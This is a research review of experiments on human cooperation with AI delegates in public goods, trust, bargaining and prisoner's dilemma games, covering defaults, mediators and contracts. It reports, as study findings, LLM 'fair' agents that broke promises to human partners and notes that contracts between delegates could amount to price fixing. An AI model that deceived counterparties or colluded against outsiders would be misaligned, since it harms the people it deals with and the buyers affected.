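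The same people then played a weakest-link game, in which each group member chooses how many of 20 hours to work on a joint project and everyone's return depends on the lowest number chosen. Anyone who expects the others to work 20 hours does best by working 20 too. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that possible AI use would raise effort, because an AI could point this out. Instead, average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4, and in this game participants did expect less from the others.

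Suspicion of AI advice had some basis, though how much depended on the model. The researchers asked two models 100 times each how much to contribute to the public good. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and the full 20 tokens in 54.

The Bonn result seems to conflict with the finding that people treat an unidentified partner like a person. One possible reason is that participants in Bonn could not use AI themselves, but some of the others could. They may have held back partly because others had an advantage they lacked. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, everyone in the secret condition had a turn as the player who could delegate. Repeating the Bonn experiment with some other aid, such as advice from an expert, would show how much of the fall was due to AI.

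### A machine playing for itself or for a person

Much of the research on the machine penalty concerns machines that do not act on anyone's behalf. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but took advantage of them more. In a trust game, 75 percent of second players repaid a human partner's cooperation, while only 34 percent repaid an AI's. Participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not machines.

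Few experiments have given the machine's earnings to a person. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* examined the instructions of 160 behavioural studies. Two paid the earnings to someone who had helped create the machine, and seven more paid them to a person who had no part in the task.

Participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues cooperated less with ChatGPT even though they knew a person would receive its payoff. Their reasons may have differed from those in the earlier research. They rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy than people, and they cooperated less with it even in the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator costs the defector money. Karpus and colleagues found no significant fall in cooperation in their stag hunt. Distrust therefore probably matters more when ChatGPT represents someone, although Dvorak's participants also said they cared less about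 equality when it was deciding.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 American participants bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two members could settle the division. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI". The researchers told some groups that the AI players were independent agents and others that they were acting for people who had delegated to them. Every player was actually human, and nobody knew their own label.

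In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less per round than the others (£0.73 compared with £0.88). The gap was £0.16 when the instructions described independent agents and £0.15 when they described delegates. Given the margins of error, a modest difference between these gaps is possible, but there was little sign that people treated an AI better because it represented someone.

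Most of the gap came from receiving worse terms in agreements rather than being excluded from them. Players who appeared as AI joined 83.5 percent of the final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for those who appeared as human, but they received less even when all three players agreed. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds with the same partners. Players in this game divide a fixed number of points, so the results show how people treat someone's delegate but do not measure whether people contribute less to a shared good.

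### Do people hold delegates to a different standard?

People might treat delegates worse because they think different rules apply to them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* by asking 2,658 people to judge possible moves in two games. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would consider appropriate.

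In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Some judged a person's decision, and the rest judged a language model's decision on a person's behalf. An equal split got the highest rating in both cases. But participants rated the eight divisions that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when the model made them.

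An equal split scored 0.20 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the model made it. That is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers, such as "somewhat" and "very" appropriate, but it means that people may get less credit for a fair choice when an AI makes it for them. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when the model was deciding, though they were a minority in either case.

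In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They thought it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but more acceptable to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from a model. Since a generous offer doesn't take advantage of anyone, this may reflect unease about letting a model make the offer at all.

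By contrast, people judged a model's refusal of an offer about as appropriate as a person's. A principal may therefore attract less disapproval for an agent that refuses unfair offers than for one that decides how to share money. However, these are judgements about hypothetical moves, and people do not always act on them. In the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues, for example, participants were more lenient toward people whose machine had failed than toward people who had themselves failed.

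### When the penalty disappears

According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the machine penalty is clearest when people meet only once and cannot communicate. In two experiments with repeated play, the penalty was small or absent under some conditions.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each group contained three people and a bot, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. Players had 100 tokens per round and saw only the group's total contribution. How much people gave depended on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. The AI label lowered contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction.

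That estimate adjusts for contributions in the previous round, so it may miss part of any effect that built up earlier. But average contributions also differed by only a few tokens, and people were no less cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

People also contributed similar amounts whether the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average. They saw only the total, so they could not tell what the bot was doing and had little to reward or resent. Tenants who can see the level of a shared battery but not who is using it are in a similar position. If they could see each household's use, they might respond less favourably to a neighbour's agent, as people might to the bot if they could see its contributions.

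Having mostly human partners may also have helped. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and co-authors, in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. But a mostly human group does not always treat machines better. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, where players could see who made each proposal, the earnings gap was almost twice as large when two of the three players appeared as human as when only one did.

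Behaviour mattered much more in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 Chinese students. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each decision. Some were paired only with other people, while others were paired with agents built on GPT-4 that had one of three personas. The selfish agents pursued their own payoff, the cooperative agents tried to maximise the joint payoff, and the fair agents considered both players' interests but gave slightly more weight to their own.

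When participants knew what kind of partner they had, those facing fair agents cooperated about as much as people did with each other. The difference of 0.11 standard deviations was not significant, though the data can't rule out cooperation being lower by up to about a third of a standard deviation. Compared with cooperation between people, cooperation was 0.52 standard deviations lower with cooperative agents and 0.97 lower with selfish ones.

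The cooperative agents kept every promise and always cooperated, which left participants free to take advantage of them. Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, but participants still rated fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners. Participants broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people, but they also reached more agreements with fair agents.

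These results do not show that delegates should break promises. The researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately from the rest of the persona, so the fair agents may have succeeded for another reason, such as seeming less willing to be exploited. The agents also did not represent anyone. When a delegate does represent someone, a person who loses money because it broke a promise may blame the person it represents as well as the machine.

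## Which defaults and rules keep delegated decisions cooperative?

A default is the setting an AI delegate uses unless the person it acts for changes it. For example, a landlord who installs an energy agent in every flat has to choose how much each agent will initially draw from the shared battery. No published experiment appears to have given people an AI delegate preset to cooperate and let them change it. The nearest evidence comes from games in which people saw a suggested choice before making their own, or in which a preset contribution was used for anyone who failed to turn up.

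### What a preset changes

*Nudge for (the Public) Good* (Fosgaard and Piovesan, 2015) tested the preset most like a delegate's program. In the study, 227 economics students in Copenhagen filled in a table saying how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Some students' tables started with a zero in every cell, some with numbers matching the others' average contribution, and some blank.

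Of the students who saw zeros, 91 percent overwrote the presets, as did 82 percent of those who saw matching numbers, but the presets still affected what they wrote. Answers averaged 7.9 tokens among students who had seen zeros and 9.5 among those who had seen matching numbers. In a later ten-round game without presets, students who had seen matching numbers contributed about 2 tokens more per round than those who had seen zeros. Students who had started with a blank table fell in between and did not differ significantly from those who had seen matching numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the cooperative preset.

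Presets also affect generosity. *Default pull* describes a dictator game in which changing the preselected option could shift the average gift by 17 percent of the money available.

*From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested presets in the common-resource game in which four players do best as a group by taking 11 tokens each. Each of the 412 participants could take 1 to 30 tokens per round. A player who takes x tokens when the whole group takes X earns x × (2.3 − 0.025X), so the group earns about 53 points if everyone takes 11 and nothing if everyone takes 23. For the first five of ten rounds, the screen showed a preset of 11, a preset of 23, or no preset. Players could change any preset they were shown.

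| Preset | Average taken in rounds 1 to 5 | Group's earnings per round if everyone took that average |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.1 | 48 |
| None | 15.9 | 45 |
| 23 | 18.8 | 32 |

The selfish preset had more than three times the effect of the cooperative one. It was somewhat further than the cooperative preset from what people took without a preset, but not by enough to explain the difference. Its effect also lasted as long as it was on the screen, while the effect of the cooperative preset had faded by the fourth round. Neither effect persisted after the researchers removed the presets.

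Persuasion by an AI assistant produced the same imbalance. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,283 people played a five-round collective-risk game in small groups. In some groups, players chose a contribution, discussed it with an AI assistant and then made a final decision. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions and group success, but only for the first few rounds. Assistants that gave people excuses for contributing less had larger and longer-lasting effects. A company that ships delegates with selfish defaults may therefore reduce cooperation more than cooperative defaults would increase it.

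### Presets that act for absent people

Those players saw the preset every time they made a decision, whereas someone who delegates may not look at the settings for weeks. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2023) came closer to this situation in *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging*, which used a ten-day public goods game. Their 1,080 participants, recruited from the German public, had 80 units to divide each day. If a participant missed a day, the system contributed a preset amount for them. Depending on the group, this was nothing, all 80 units, or an amount the participant had chosen on the first day and could not change.

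When the presets were private, groups with the full preset contributed about 30 percent more than groups with the zero preset. Participants with the full preset missed about 15 percent of days, and the preset payments on those days would explain most of the increase. On the days people took part, they contributed about as much on average under either preset, though their contributions declined over time only under the zero preset.

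People who set their own preset chose to contribute 44 percent of the money on average, and the most common choice was exactly half. Only about 7 percent chose to contribute everything. Total contributions were not significantly higher with these presets than with the zero preset. The full preset worked by committing absent people to much more than most of them would have chosen, which is hard to defend if they have forgotten about it.

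A language-model delegate may also fail to follow the default it is given. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that pre-filled values shifted models' choices in two social dilemmas, and that the wording mattered more than which model made the choice. The values had less effect when the wording allowed the model to depart from them and more effect when it sounded like an instruction.

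### A direct test

A direct test of defaults could use the four-player public goods game, with 20 tokens for each player. Researchers would randomly assign groups to delegates preset to contribute 20 tokens, preset to contribute nothing, or given no preset. Changing a preset would be as easy as accepting it. In two more conditions, people would play directly, with the contribution field either prefilled with 20 or left blank. Comparing these with the delegate conditions would show whether a preset has more influence when a machine will carry it out. The delegate should be a simple program that contributes exactly the chosen amount.

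The main outcome would be each person's first setting, recorded before they see what others have done. If settings have a standard deviation of 7 tokens, researchers would need about 200 people per condition, or 1,000 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-token difference between two conditions. Participants would then play ten rounds in their groups and could change their settings after each one. This would show whether people abandon a cooperative setting once someone else has profited from it, and whether the group still earns more in the end.

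### Machines that help and machines that take over

Designers also have to choose how much of a decision the machine makes. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people drove small robotic cars over the internet toward each other on a single-lane road. A driver who left the road lost 75 percent of their speed. Each player could earn up to $1.50 per round, and the bonus shrank with every second they took. This is a snowdrift game, because each driver wants the other to give way but a collision is worst for both. Over ten rounds, a pair could share the lost earnings fairly by taking turns giving way.

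Some cars braked automatically when they came close to an obstacle, which gave drivers more time but left the decision to them. Others steered off the road automatically at the last moment. Some pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which only one driver gave way, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, no messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
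|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Braking assistance made drivers more likely to give way, though the increase in turn-taking was not significant. Steering assistance eliminated turn-taking because it changed the payoffs. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and swerving costs 4. Without assistance, a driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve and earn 6, because a collision earns nothing. If the cars swerve automatically at a cost of 3, a driver who keeps going earns at least 7. Neither driver then has a selfish reason to give way, even though taking turns would earn each an average of 8.

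Drivers with steering assistance were less considerate in the experiment. However, automatic swerving cost so little that they earned more than anyone else, including pairs who took turns without assistance. Among pairs who could send messages, assisted drivers earned 65 cents per round, compared with 56 cents for unassisted drivers.

The stronger evidence against automatic steering comes from a condition that combined it with braking. The automatic manoeuvre then took longer than swerving by hand, so drivers would have earned the most by taking turns. Yet pairs who could exchange messages took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds. In another condition, Shirado and colleagues switched the steering assistance off halfway through, and drivers did not start giving way significantly more often. That condition had only 15 pairs, so a moderate recovery could have gone unnoticed. Tenants who let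 their agents settle every clash over the battery may similarly be out of practice at settling one themselves when the agents fail.

Delegating a decision may help when people's own choices would prevent a good deal. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and co-authors had 243 people trade chips in groups of three. Each group played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on moves the player had drafted, and one with a delegate that moved without asking. The same language model played all three roles, and players could ignore it on any turn.

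Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 54 percent of the maximum possible gain from trade. Access to the delegate was associated with an increase of 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and 1 for the adviser. The delegate's increase was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after the researchers corrected for testing three roles (p = 0.10). The comparison group also came from a separate study, so the delegate's advantage is only suggestive.

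The researchers attribute this result to a "human filter". Players edited 29 percent of the offers they requested from the adviser, and about half of those edits made the trade smaller. Only about 30 percent of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may have contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond.

When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent no AI. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, a compromise in which the delegate's move goes ahead unless its owner vetoes it within a set time. This would also need testing in a social dilemma, because a good trade in the chip game benefits both sides, whereas an owner sharing a battery might veto the moves that help the neighbours.

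### Making cooperation pay

Defaults and interfaces leave the temptation to defect in place, but rules that apply to all the delegates can remove it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rules in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator nothing.

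A contract can change these payoffs by moving points between the players. For example, both players could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points.

| Other player's choice | Cooperate, no contract | Defect, no contract | Cooperate, with contract | Defect, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the contract, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. The contract reverses this, so even a delegate that only maximizes its owner's earnings should cooperate.

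A mediator achieves something similar without payments. It is a third party that announces in advance how it will play for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one does. When one player uses the mediator, the other earns 2 by using it too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating independently. When one player stays out, the mediator protects the other by defecting on their behalf, so using it is never worse than the alternatives.

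Repetition instead encourages cooperation because defecting now can lose a player points in later rounds. In the experiments, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each. A player who defects against someone who will then defect for the rest of the game can expect only 7, with 3 points at once and 4 later. Reputation works similarly when partners change every round, as long as players can see how a new partner has behaved before.

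Tewolde and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash play in every combination, and told each to maximise its own points. The models drafted the contracts and the mediators' plans and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, first with all the models equally common and then after a simulation in which users switched to models that earned more.

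| Rule | Gain achieved, equal mix of models | Gain achieved after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each kind of rule can sustain full cooperation, so the gaps between rules reflect how well these models used each one. Reputation did worst partly because the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

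In *CoopEval*, cooperation became more common when users switched to higher-earning models, but in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, such switching spread exploitative delegates. One likely reason for the difference is that the *CoopEval* games had only two or three players. Willis and colleagues also let users explicitly ask for exploitation.

Nobody's money was at stake in *CoopEval*, and the software enforced every contract. Neighbours who wanted such a contract would need a meter to record each household's use and someone to collect the payments.

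Contracts also can't cover everything. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) give the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require both to take part, but it can't easily specify how much effort is enough. The researchers prove that self-interested agents will fall short of the best outcome when the same rules must cover situations that call for different actions. The proof applies only if, in some of those situations, no available rule makes the best outcome worth choosing for a selfish agent.

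Their remedy is to build agents that give weight to other people's payoffs. Such an agent maximises its owner's payoff plus λ times the total payoff for everyone, where λ is the weight given to the group. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting raises the owner's payoff by 1 point and lowers the group's total by 1 point, so the agent cooperates if λ is greater than 1. In simulations where language models shared a resource, prosocial agents preserved it better than selfish ones under every type of contract tested.

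### Publishing programs, revising them and answering for them

People often cooperate less when told that a machine is deciding, as Dvorak and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Telling them what the machine will do could make them more cooperative, since a mediator works only because its plan is public.

In some groups, Diederich and colleagues showed participants the average preset of the other three members. People did not choose significantly more generous presets when others could see the average. When presets were private, groups that set their own contributed significantly less than groups with the full preset, but this difference was no longer significant when the average was visible. Knowing that others had committed to giving something may have reassured people, though the experiment involved no AI. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work a stronger kind of disclosure, in which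 agents can read each other's code before they act.

Letting people revise their programs has had mixed results. Groups that missed their target in a collective-risk game paid in more after revising, but students' trading agents broke more promises. The groups shared a target while the students competed for grades, so revision may help most when a group can see how far it fell short. Neither study randomly assigned who could revise, so neither can show whether being able to revise caused these changes.

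Holding principals responsible is the least tested of these designs. People cheated much less when they had to write explicit rules than when they set a vague goal, which suggests that keeping a readable record of each principal's instructions could help. But if the agent chose how to carry out those instructions, the record may not settle who is to blame. *Choose Your Agent* calls this an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear whether the principal, the algorithm or its developers are responsible.

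An experiment could tell half the principals that the people affected will see their instructions and can fine them. It could adapt the design of *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), in which people read advice from an AI or a human, then chose between a selfish option and one that gave more to charity, and evaluators judged their choices. In the new experiment, participants would instruct a delegate instead of reading advice. Comparing the two groups would show whether the prospect of a fine changes what people ask for.

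### The price of a cooperative delegate

People may soon stop using an agent that gives up their money, since they are reluctant to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers, and RC Trust found that they delegate again when it pays. The common-resource players also took about 15 tokens despite a preset of 11, so most of the restraint the preset suggested was lost.

Cooperative delegates can also lose out to less cooperative ones. Under contracts in *CoopEval*, Claude achieved only 56 percent of the possible gain, while Gemini without reasoning achieved 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents will exploit prosocial ones unless cooperative agents can be certified. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with λ above 1 cooperates even with a known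 defector and earns its owner nothing.

The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* describes a simulation in which machines that always cooperated raised cooperation only in proportion to their number. Making every delegate cooperate unconditionally may therefore not lead the people around it to cooperate more.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how a moral AI could gradually reduce demand for itself. People in the model choose AI agents to act for them, and preferences that earn more become more common over time. A moral AI can raise cooperation at first, but it can also change the payoffs so that cooperative preferences become rarer, until too few people want the AI. No individual becomes more selfish in this model, and nobody has tested its prediction on real users.

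Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each seller earns 2 points instead of 1, but if buyers lose 3 points, society is worse off. The contract that solved the dilemma would make a seller pay its rival for offering a lower price, which is price fixing. Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in using their results for this reason. A rule for delegates must therefore specify whose losses count. For example, it might let neighbours' agents agree on how to share a battery but forbid sellers' agents to agree on prices.
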